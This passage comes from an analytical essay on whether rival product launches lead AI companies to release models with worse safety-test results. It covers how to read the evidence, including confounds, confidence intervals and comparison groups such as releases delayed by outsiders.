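| News reports cluster near rival launches, but poor scores do not | Press attention |
| Scores worsen near rivals, but testing time does not change | Tied: weaker safeguards, or a difference nobody measured |
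| Testing is shorter near rivals, but scores do not worsen | Tied: the lost time did no harm, or the tests missed the harm |

The combination in the first row would be strong evidence, because each competing explanation accounts for only part of it. It would not be proof, because a company might save its most ambitious features for contested launches and also have less time to test them, and the size term would correct for this only roughly.

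Checking which test questions had different results from one version to the next would help with the harder cases. If a model fails questions that its predecessor passed, and those questions test an ability both versions have, the cause is more likely to be a lost fix than a new feature. But haste can also cause a fix to be lost, so this check cannot replace comparing releases close to rivals' launches with other releases.

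### How to read a finding of no effect

An estimate of *β* near zero is hard to interpret without its confidence interval. If the estimate is 0.5 points with a 95% interval from −4 to 5, rival launches could still be raising failure rates by several points. If the interval runs from −1 to 1, it is hard to argue that they have a large effect on the measured faults, provided the coders identified pressure reasonably well.

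Even a precise estimate of zero could not rule out harm from constant competition, which would affect all releases equally, whether or not they came near a rival's. If competition added five points to every release's failure rate, *q* in the coding formula would be 100% and *p* would be zero, because every release, including those coded as unpressured, would be under pressure. The model's developer and period terms would absorb those five points, which would look like ordinary differences between companies and years.

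To detect the effect of constant pressure, a test needs some developers or releases that face less of it. Hill and Stein could use publicly funded laboratories as a comparison, but no publicly funded developer releases models comparable to OpenAI's or Google's. Releases delayed by outsiders could also serve as a comparison, because such delays give a company more time without removing its competitors. The US government's request to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol is one example. If such delays became common and the delayed models scored no better than others, lack of time would look less important, though competition could still affect which dangers companies choose to test for.

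A precisely estimated effect of zero would therefore be evidence against the commercial-pressure hypothesis. Critics could still make the broader claim that competition makes AI less safe, but they would need evidence other than launch dates.
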